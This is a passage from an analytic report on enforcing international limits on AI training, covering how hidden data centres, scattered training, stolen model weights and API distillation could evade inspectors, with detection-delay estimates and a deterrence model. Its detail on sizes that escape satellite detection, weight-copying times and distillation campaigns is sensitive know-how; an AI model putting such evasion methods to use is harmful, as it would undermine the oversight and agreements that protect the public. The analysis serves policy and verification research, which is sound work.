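The two estimates give similar numbers of chips but different percentages of the world's compute. Smugglers moved about 3% of it into China while the United States was trying to stop them, and Plan A assumes that at most 1.5% would escape a deal. Growth in the world's stock of chips explains part of the difference. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimated for 2025 will be only 0.3% of them. But training a model takes a certain number of chips, whatever share of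 the world's stock they make up. A deal that starts later, when the stock is larger, could therefore leave more chips hidden even if inspectors find the same percentage.

### Satellites

Satellite images can show how a building gets rid of heat, though not what is inside it. An H100 uses about a kilowatt, including its share of the rest of the server, so 10,000 of them give off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building could cover as little as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention.

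Operators with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually install smaller air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. For 100, ordinary commercial air conditioning is enough, and nothing on the outside distinguishes the building from its neighbours.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is a test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single study using public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

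An unusual building doesn't prove that a country is hiding a data centre. If a country had a million small commercial buildings and 3% had cooling towers, analysts would have 30,000 candidates to check. They could discard most of these quickly, but each remaining one would need a closer look. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the country under suspicion can refuse to let them in. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery even when the site is underground, but only from nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

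### Electricity use

A utility's records could help inspectors find a hidden data centre, because it draws a nearly constant load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW.

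Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many. But there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the load of about 100 H100-equivalents, and millions of other businesses use about as much power. Inspectors would also need the electricity utility's cooperation, which they might not get in a state that was breaking the agreement.

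Electricity use is most revealing at the largest sites. A single site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 500 MW, roughly three times the capacity of the substation that helped to expose Iraq's plant at Tarmiya. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the figure could be somewhat lower.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power use | What satellite images show | What electricity records show |
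|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment | A load as large as that of a big factory |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that look out of place | A steady load, like that of a mine or paper mill |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | The same coolers as on a hospital or supermarket | A steady load, like that of a hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | The same load as millions of other businesses |

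### Chip records and informants

Chip records work for sites of any size because inspectors can follow the chips instead of looking for the building. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors stationed at these companies could track every new chip to a declared site.

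Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began, because they do not think anyone could build a secret factory for such chips in the next few years. The hidden stock could therefore shrink as chips failed, but it could hardly grow. Inspectors lack this advantage with uranium, which a state can mine and enrich at home.

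Records of older chips are much less complete. A chip may have changed hands several times since its first sale, and small buyers leave fewer documents than large ones.

Informants are the least predictable source, but they mattered in several of the nuclear cases. An Iraqi engineer described his country's programme to inspectors after he fled, and photographs from inside al-Kibar confirmed what the building was. A large training run also needs specialists, whose colleagues may wonder why they have changed jobs or stopped publishing. A smaller site has fewer people who could tip off inspectors, a smaller cooling plant and a lower electricity bill, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on chip records.

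One discovery can reveal many earlier violations. Epoch AI made this point about smugglers, who often repeat the same scheme, so catching one smuggler also exposes shipments that investigators missed. Similarly, a hidden data centre's purchase records might lead inspectors to other hidden sites.

### Training scattered over many sites

A developer can also divide a training run among several sites that exchange their results. This is less efficient than training in one building, because data moves much more slowly between distant sites than between neighbouring chips. But researchers are reducing the amount of data the sites must exchange, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make limits on compute harder to enforce. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for large scattered collections of chips as well as single hidden data centres.

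MIRI's draft agreement would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared site, whatever the chips were used for. An inspector who found an undeclared room full of chips would therefore not have to prove that someone had used them for training.

One cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need two years to reach the draft's cap, but several working together could reach it sooner. On the same assumptions, 1,000 such clusters could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year if the distance between them did not slow training, or in two years at half that efficiency. Matching a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take more than 31,000 clusters. Scattered training therefore seriously threatens the draft's low cap, but it is a poor way to run a very large project.

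Scattering also gives inspectors more chances to find a site. If a violator divides its chips among 50 sites, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors have a 92% chance of finding at least one that year. The chances might not be independent, since the same precautions would probably protect every site, but anyone who knew about all 50 could also expose them all.

The draft's limit of 16 is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably identify, so its rule on small clusters depends almost entirely on chip records and informants. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap a site's computing speed at 10<sup>19</sup> or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, or about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would have a much better chance of enforcing those caps, but each would let a violator legally use far more compute.

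### No real case gives a detection delay

No international agreement yet forbids an AI training run, so every figure for the detection delay at a hidden data centre is a guess. The closest comparison is with hidden nuclear sites, which took between one and nine years to detect. A data centre with 500,000 H100-equivalents would use far more electricity than a secret centrifuge plant and should be easier to find. A site a hundredth of that size might be harder to find than Fordow was.

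The only evidence specific to AI comes from chip smuggling, and it concerns shipments rather than data centres. In one American case, prosecutors describe an October 2023 order for servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The chip manufacturer reviewed the order in early February 2024 and could not verify who would use the chips, according to the US Justice Department. The sale fell through. In April 2024 one of the defendants allegedly tried again on behalf of a second Thai company. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, according to press reports.

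Suspicion arose after about four months in that case, and charges came after more than two years. Epoch AI notes a similarly long gap between an official hold on shipments and the public indictment in the largest smuggling case. The detection delay in each case ends somewhere between the two dates, because investigators often have convincing evidence well before they publish it.

Without real cases, one can only test assumptions. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a hidden site each year. They would then have a 49% chance of finding it within three years and an 89% chance within ten, but only about a 2% chance in any given month. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the violator needs.

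### A month for a model, a decade for a decisive advantage

Suppose that a violator has hidden 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is within all the ranges above. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips do useful work 35% of the time, then

500,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day

A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 33 days, or 12 days under the more generous assumptions that Scher and colleagues made for declared sites. At 35% utilisation, a violator with 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about 12 weeks for the same run, and one with 2.8 million would need six days.

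A run of this size is 500 times larger than the MIRI draft would allow. It is also slightly larger than any run known when Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* appeared. That analysis described 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP as about 500 times the compute of the largest training run to date, which implies a record of about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers have probably passed this record since.

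The run itself is so short that inspectors would have little hope of catching it. They would have to find the site while the violator was still gathering chips and preparing the building. If those preparations took a year, the breakout time for the first model would be 13 months. With one month for the response, inspectors would need convincing evidence within a year to have any warning margin. Most of the hidden nuclear projects went undetected for longer than that.

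The AI Futures Project reached a much more reassuring estimate. According to Alexander, it calculated that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, also thinks a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

Both results can be right because the month is the time needed to train one model, while the decade is the time needed to overtake everyone else. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are available for AI research in early 2029. That is 200 times the violator's 500,000, so the other parties have enough chips to repeat its month-long run in about four hours, although the deal's restrictions on training would prevent them from doing so all at once.

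The project's rule that ten times as much compute makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast gives a rough idea of where the decade comes from. In the scenario's version of an uncontrolled race, getting from automated programming to superintelligence takes about a year. A project with 2 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's, has 50 times less compute than the 100 million used for research, so it would need

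5<sup>log₁₀(50)</sup> × 1 year ≈ 15 years

With 1.5%, it would need about 12 years, close to the project's own figure. This calculation leaves out much of the real model, but it shows that the decade depends mainly on the shortage of chips.

### Whether others stand still or keep going

A hidden project would be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects continue to improve, reaching the level of top human experts by 2035, so a violator would have to catch up with them before overtaking them. Under a complete halt, such as the one MIRI proposes, a violator would take the lead with its first successful model and widen it with every later one.

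Participants in an online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) disagreed about how much hidden chips would help a country. A defender of Plan A argued that 100,000 of them would give it little advantage if its rivals also had advanced AI, but might give it an advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A critic answered that a secret AI would be less useful in that world because there would be no vast data centres or robot factories for it to take over. Its owner would have to build them, and other countries would notice and probably bomb them.

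Both arguments are plausible, and which one matters more depends on how a leader would use its advantage. A sudden cyberattack needs only software, and a halt leaves rivals less able to defend themselves against it. An army of robots also needs factories, so a shortage of them protects everyone.

### Three ways to shorten the decade

The 15-year figure assumes that the violator must do all its research on its own chips, using roughly the methods available when the deal began. It also assumes that the deal begins a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The table shows the results of changing these assumptions one at a time in the simple formula above. These results are illustrations, not forecasts by the AI Futures Project.

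| Assumption | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of 1% | 40 years |
| 1% of world compute | 15 years |
| 1%, and a single company with a quarter of the research compute could finish in a year | 6 years |
| 1%, and the deal starts three months before superintelligence | 4 years |
| 1%, and better algorithms make each chip ten times as effective from the start | 3 years |
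| 1%, and outside research makes each chip three times as effective every year | A little over 3 years |
| 1%, with the tenfold better algorithms and the three-month start | 9 months |

#### Leaked algorithms

Plan A relies on adding chips rather than improving software, partly because better software could leak to hidden projects. Hamamoto explains that the plan's designers also value being able to reverse course, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

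The same plan requires companies to publish almost all their AI research. One critic in the discussion thought this would defeat the plan's purpose, because he expected researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict who could learn and share new methods, as the United States did with radar and nuclear weapons. Another participant estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a small laboratory or a hidden project would be unlikely to find such a method alone.

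Restricting publication would not stop the American and Chinese governments from secretly running a very efficient method. If their officials monitored each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of the method and could use it. A participant asked how the deal would survive that. The critic replied that the deal would still be better than letting everyone have the method, but expected a catastrophe within a few years either way.

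#### Falling compute needs

Even without a dramatic discovery, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, near the limit of what satellites can detect, would need about four and a half years to perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the trend continued for three years, the same ability would require 1/27 of the compute, and the site could finish in two months.

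Inspectors would therefore have to search for smaller and smaller sites to prevent the same danger. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of an agreement most likely to fail first, because the other checks depend less on the size of the site. Alexander, who supports Plan A, accepts that such a deal becomes impossible once anyone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. He thinks governments could slow the trend cheaply but might need authoritarian measures to stop it completely.

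#### A late start

The hidden project would start with whatever its country had achieved before the deal. According to Hamamoto, in the AI Futures Project's scenario of an uncontrolled race, AI automates programming in early 2030 and becomes superhuman at AI research by the middle of that year. By then only about half a year of the race would remain, and a violator would have copies of the models already doing the research.

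Defenders of the plan agree that the deal's start date matters. One wrote that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal started deep into the period of rapid AI self-improvement, but was comfortable with a start about a year before AI had automated programming. A government may agree to a deal only after something has frightened it, though, which would probably be later. An early deal would also be easier to verify because there would be fewer chips to find.

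The decade could also be too short. Chips fail, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, and a project cut off from new supplies could not replace them. A hidden project would also have fewer researchers than the open ones. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project lists covert projects among the subjects that need more study and calls its present model a best guess. Members of the team disagreed about it while writing the plan.

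Suppose that detecting a hidden data centre takes three to seven years, as it did with Fordow, and that governments need another year to respond. If the violator needs 15 years, the warning margin is 7 to 11 years, so inspectors could miss the site for a long time and still find it before it does the most harm. If the violator has much better algorithms and needs only three years, governments would respond one to five years too late.

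## Theft of model weights

A project with hidden chips can skip the training run by stealing the weights of a model that somebody else has already trained. This resembles stealing finished bomb material instead of building centrifuges, but stolen weights are harder to detect and recover. Inspectors who weigh a uranium stockpile will find that some is missing, and police may recover it before anyone uses it. A weight thief copies a file and leaves the original in place, so no inventory will show a loss. Recovering the stolen file might not end the thief's access, because the thief may have made more copies.

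In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but they continued to circulate.

A theft of model weights is complete once the thief has the whole file, and after that the other parties can only limit what the thief does with the model. Illegal foam factories and hidden centrifuges, by contrast, have to run for months or years to do their harm, so a response partway through still prevents some of it.

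### How long the copying takes

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their size. For comparison, Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters fill one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Over a network,

copying time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes / connection speed in bits per second

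| Connection speed | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 46 days |

At office speeds, the copying would be finished before most security teams had looked into the first alarm. A developer can slow it down by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. The limit can be low because these machines mostly send out text, which takes up little space. If it were 10 gigabytes a day, one terabyte would take 100 days to leave, and a security team that noticed after a month could stop the theft with 70% of the file not yet copied. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

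### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins at companies around the world. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intruder in the firm's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That figure includes many criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Koreans who had taken remote computing jobs at foreign companies. Intruders who used one espionage tool stayed for nearly 400 days.

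These figures probably understate the detection delay for a weight theft. They cover only intruders who were eventually found, and they measure only the time until the victim notices the intruder. The detection delay runs until there is convincing evidence that somebody copied the weights, and that evidence may no longer exist. Companies commonly keep network records for 90 days, so in more than half of the espionage cases, a company with that policy would have deleted the records of the intruder's first weeks by the time it noticed the intruder.

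Two state intrusions lasted longer than the median. Russian intelligence began entering American government agencies and businesses through the software company SolarWinds in the spring of 2020. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation that December, about nine months later, after finding intruders in its own network. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon was inside several American telephone companies. They thought the campaign had probably lasted one to two years, and at the end of 2024 they could not say when the hackers would be removed.

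A hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and read staff discussions about the company's technology. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* reported the intrusion in July 2024, about 15 months later. According to the *Times*, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. A government that relied on public reports would have learned of the intrusion more than a year after OpenAI did.

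### The Google trade-secrets case

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer is by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 without Google noticing. He uploaded more files to another account on 2 December 2023, and Google detected this and questioned him within six days. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

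Google learned around 29 December that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first and almost eight months after the last. The delay occurred because Google logged its employees' file transfers but had not examined the records. Similarly, stations in Korea and Japan had recorded CFC-11 for years before anyone published what the measurements implied.

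Google and the FBI responded quickly once they had the evidence. Google locked Ding's laptop remotely, and agents searched for evidence on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. The penalties took far longer. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The Justice Department is appealing that decision. In September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. On 19 October, two years and ten months after Google found the uploads, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected with Ding, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google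 engineer* (2026) reported. China called the sanctions egregious.

No one has shown that Ding took a model. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists stolen secrets about chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Someone with those secrets still has to build the supercomputer and train a model on it, but anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights.

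### No confirmed theft by December 2026

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. The nearest cases involve other secrets. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. The device had been there for days. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, and prosecutors charged him with planting it. He has not been convicted. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a Vox article, reports that OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

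That month, a wave of break-ins affected at least 14 platforms where programmers build and host AI applications, according to a count by the security firm Wiz reported in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One of the platforms, Fireworks AI, said it had found no evidence that the intruder reached any models.

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic says Chinese developers had stayed close to American ones by using smuggled or rented chips and by copying abilities on a large scale through American models' public interfaces. It does not include theft of weights among its explanations.

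The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who runs the model in private creates no bill, no missing stock and no public trace. A victim may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. Security at the leading developers has been poor enough to make a theft plausible. In September 2026, CBS News reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026).

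According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, OpenAI staff had argued before the end of 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

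### Stolen access and stolen weights

Criminals who steal a password or access key can run a company's AI models at its expense, and the victim has a good chance of noticing because it gets the bill. In one of the October cases that Wiz traced, thieves tested a stolen key within 30 minutes. Starting on the fourth day, they made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, until the victim fixed the problem.

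Theft can go unnoticed for a while even when it runs up a bill. Thieves used a key belonging to METR for three weeks in 2026 and consumed about $600,000 of credit, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR normally used so much computing that the extra use did not stand out, and the key had no spending limit.

When an access key is stolen, the owner can cancel it on discovering the theft, and the thief loses the model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal service that resold stolen access and had several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked the keys. A response within minutes therefore ends all future benefit to the thief, but the owner of stolen weights has no key to revoke.

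The developer's safeguards also stop working once the weights are stolen. A developer can monitor how customers use a model on its own computers and ban those who misuse it, but someone with the weights can run the model on private hardware and strip out its refusals. Justin Cappos, a New York University professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on models whose developers publish the weights "effectively meaningless". The same would be true of a stolen model.

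### What the thief can do with the file

To run a stolen model, a thief needs enough chips to hold all its weights in memory at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice 16, which is two standard servers. By coincidence, MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents undeclared.

Suppose that one copy of the model can run 50 AI agents at once. A thief who wanted 1,000 agents to look for flaws in computer networks would need 20 copies, which would run on 320 H100s. These would use about a third of a megawatt, and satellites could not distinguish the building from a shop. A million agents for AI research would need 320,000 H100s. That many chips would require a large data centre, and the number is near the low end of estimates of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The need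 for chips would therefore do little to limit a first cyberattack but would greatly limit a research programme.

The thief also lacks the people, data and code that produced the model. It can run the model without them, though engineers may need some weeks to get an unusual design working. Improving the model is harder, because the thief cannot tell from the weights which data the developer used or which experiments failed. A state with a competent AI industry has researchers who could work out much of this. An insider could also take the code. NDTV's sources said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects.

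The thief can train the stolen model a little further with few chips. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for MIRI's draft agreement, 1,000 H100-equivalents would take about 28 hours to reach the draft's limit on further training, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

### How quickly the model goes out of date

A stolen model improves only if the thief can improve it, while the developer continues to build better ones. At the pace METR measured, the length of task the best models can finish grows about tenfold in a year. After a year, a thief who only ran the stolen model would be limited to tasks about a tenth as long as those the newest model could finish.

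How far behind the thief already was matters more. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American developers were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and called that estimate uncertain. A Chinese developer that is six months behind and steals the newest American model gains about six months, because its own work would have reached the same level by then. It gains more if it uses the stolen model to speed up its research. Anthropic wants the United States to lengthen the lead to between 12 and 24 months by restricting chips. Each theft would then gain the thief two to four times as much time, although it would have fewer chips on which to use the model.

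During a race, stolen weights lose value every month as developers train better models, which limits the harm from the theft. If an agreement halted new training, a stolen model would still be among the best in the world five years later, and any improvement the thief made would put it ahead. Existing weights therefore need stronger protection under such an agreement than during a race.

### Copying abilities through the public interface

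A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation and use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

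Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a modest number for a busy programmer, so the main sign of the campaigns was that hundreds of accounts sent near-identical questions about the same narrow skills. Anthropic said it traced the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms that had seen the same activity. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and argues for tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. Some of the traffic may also have come from ordinary customers of the services that resold access.

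Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic's response was only partly effective, because the reselling services open a new account when it bans one. Anthropic also released a new model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

Distillation differs from theft in ways that favour the defender. It takes weeks or months, so the sooner the developer cuts off access, the fewer answers the rival collects. The copy covers only the skills the rival asked about, and the rival needs its own capable model and advanced chips to train it. The developer can also limit how many questions each customer may ask or hide the model's step-by-step reasoning. As with CFC-11, stopping the violation late still prevents some of the harm. The danger is that a rival can repeat distillation with every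 new model, whereas a thief can't count on stealing the weights each time.

### Responses after a theft

Whether a response comes in time depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. The table below uses the earlier estimates of how long it takes to turn a model into power: two months for a serious cyberattack, one year for fast research that leads to a decisive advantage, and three years for a slower route. It assumes that the thief copies the weights soon after getting in and that the other parties take 30 days to respond.

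| Detection delay | Cyberattack after 2 months | Decisive advantage after 1 year | Decisive advantage after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 16 days | 321 days | 1,051 days |
| 122 days (espionage) | −92 days | 213 days | 943 days |
| 400 days (longest-hidden tool) | −370 days | −65 days | 665 days |

The entries are warning margins. The margin would be larger for an intruder who needs months to find the weights, because the breakout time would be longer. But 30 days is optimistic for most of the available responses.

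Restricting chips can slow a thief who needs hundreds of thousands of them. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so a Chinese project depends heavily on foreign supply. New restrictions do not affect chips the thief already has, and smugglers will evade some of the controls. Restrictions also take months or years to have an effect, which is fast enough to interfere with a long research programme but far too slow to prevent a cyberattack run on a few hundred chips.

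**Patching** is the only response that removes the harm directly. The owner still has the model and can use it to search for the same flaws as the thief. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 and then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A browser can update itself on most computers within days, but old industrial equipment may wait years for a fix, and some of it will never get one. Kutscher estimates that attackers begin using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out, so defenders were often behind even before anyone had stolen such a model.

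**Giving the model to defenders** can take only days, because the developer already has a finished product. Defenders need a version that will not refuse their requests. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. After a theft, giving access to selected hospitals, banks, utilities and software companies seems better than publishing the stolen weights. Even if the worst user already has them, publication would also give them to every other criminal.

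**Retaliation** is slowest when it goes through the courts, as Ding's case showed. A government that acts on intelligence alone could impose sanctions or attack the thief's computers within weeks. It would have to be sure who the thief was, and a state could make that harder by passing its own company's weights to a hidden site and reporting a theft. Every copy of the file cannot realistically be destroyed, but it may be possible to destroy the chips that run it if there are enough of them to be found. The threat of retaliation is most useful before the theft, when it may deter a government from stealing the weights.

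Building a better model would make the stolen one less valuable within a few months, but an agreement that bans new training would rule this out.

Chip restrictions and retaliation can both take effect in time if the thief uses the stolen model for a research programme that takes years. If the thief uses it for a cyberattack, only patching and sharing the model with defenders are fast enough, and only if they have started before anyone detects the theft. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, which let them begin repairing flaws without waiting for a theft. The detection delay matters less if a developer does this for each dangerous model before moving it to computers that a thief might reach, because the thief cannot exploit flaws that owners have already repaired.

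## What a late detection is still worth

The table compares the six cases. Measured times come from records of real events, and estimated times come from analysts' calculations. Assumed times are guesses that make the arithmetic possible.

| Case and result | Detection delay | Response time | Breakout time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned CFC-11 production: ozone recovery a few years late | 6 years (measured) | 1 year (measured) | 10 years (estimated) | +3 years |
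| Iran's declared plants under the 2015 deal: material for one bomb | 2 weeks to 3 months (estimated) | 2.5 months (estimated) | 12 months (estimated) | +6 to +9 months |
| Hidden nuclear site, al-Kibar: material for one bomb | 6 years (measured) | 5 months (measured) | 8 years (estimated) | +1.5 years |
| Declared data centre: one forbidden model | 1 to 3 weeks (assumed) | 1 month (assumed) | 12 days (estimated) | −4 to −6 weeks |
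| Declared data centre: decisive advantage | 1 to 3 weeks (assumed) | 1 month (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | +10 to +11 months |
| Hidden data centre: superintelligence with known methods | 3 to 7 years (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | 15 years (estimated) | +7 to +11 years |
| Hidden data centre: superintelligence with much better algorithms | 3 to 7 years (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | 3 years (estimated) | −1 to −5 years |
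| Stolen weights: serious cyberattack | 4 months (measured in other espionage) | 1 month (assumed) | 2 months (assumed) | −3 months |
| Stolen weights: decisive advantage | 4 months (measured in other espionage) | 1 month (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | +7 months |

The Iranian row describes the deal as designed. In practice, sanctions returned more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. Al-Kibar represents the hidden nuclear sites because the response to it has a clear date.

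Nobody has had to respond to any of these AI violations, so every response time in the AI rows is a guess. For each kind of violation, whether the margin is positive or negative depends on what the violator wants or how good its methods are.

Even when the margin is negative, the attempt to break out may have been a mistake, because the violator still faces the other parties' response.

### How late a penalty can come and still deter

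Suppose a government is deciding whether to keep an agreement with no end date. Each year it complies, it gets a benefit of c. If it cheats, it gets a larger benefit, d, each year for the k years until the others detect the violation and respond. After that it gets p each year, which is smaller than c because the others have imposed a penalty or stopped cooperating. The government also values later benefits less than earlier ones. If its discount factor δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% as much to it as the same benefit now.

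Over all future years, complying is worth c / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth

(d × (1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + p × δ<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − δ)

Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

The top of the fraction is what the government gains by cheating, and the bottom is how far its benefit falls when the penalty arrives. With c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. The delay k includes the detection delay and the response time. If δ is 0.9 a year, δ<sup>k</sup> is 0.53 after six years and 0.48 after seven, so the penalty still deters cheating if it arrives within about 6.5 years.

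| Example | Longest delay that still deters |
|---|---|
| c = 3, d = 5, p = 1, δ = 0.9 | 6.6 years |
| The penalty is harsher (p = 0) | 8.7 years |
| Cheating pays more (d = 9) | 2.7 years |
| The government is less patient (δ = 0.7) | 1.9 years |
| The government expects a penalty with a probability of only 60% | 1.7 years |
| The government expects a penalty with a probability of only 50% | None |

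The payoffs are invented, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful. In this example, doubt about the penalty weakens deterrence more than delay does. A government will comply if it is sure of a penalty in six years, but not if it thinks the others will probably argue for a while and then give up. A delay of seven years, which is how long illegal CFC-11 production lasted, would be slightly too long to deter cheating in the first row but short enough with the harsher penalty.

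Deterrence is stronger because a violator does not know in advance when the others will detect it. Discounting makes an early penalty weigh much more than a late one, so even a small chance of exposure in the first year adds a lot to deterrence. If exposure is equally likely at any moment and the penalty follows at once, the penalty in the first example still deters with an average delay of up to about 9.5 years.

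All of this assumes that the others can still impose the penalty when they respond. Suppose instead that the violator gains a decisive advantage after B years, before anyone has responded, and then gets a benefit of w each year for ever. The penalty p drops out of the calculation, so making it harsher changes nothing. With w = 10 and B = 3, cheating is worth as much as a steady benefit of about 8.6 a year, compared with 3 for complying. Patience makes cheating more attractive here, because most of the benefit comes after the violator gains the advantage, whereas a patient government is normally easier to deter.

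### The chance of catching a violation in time

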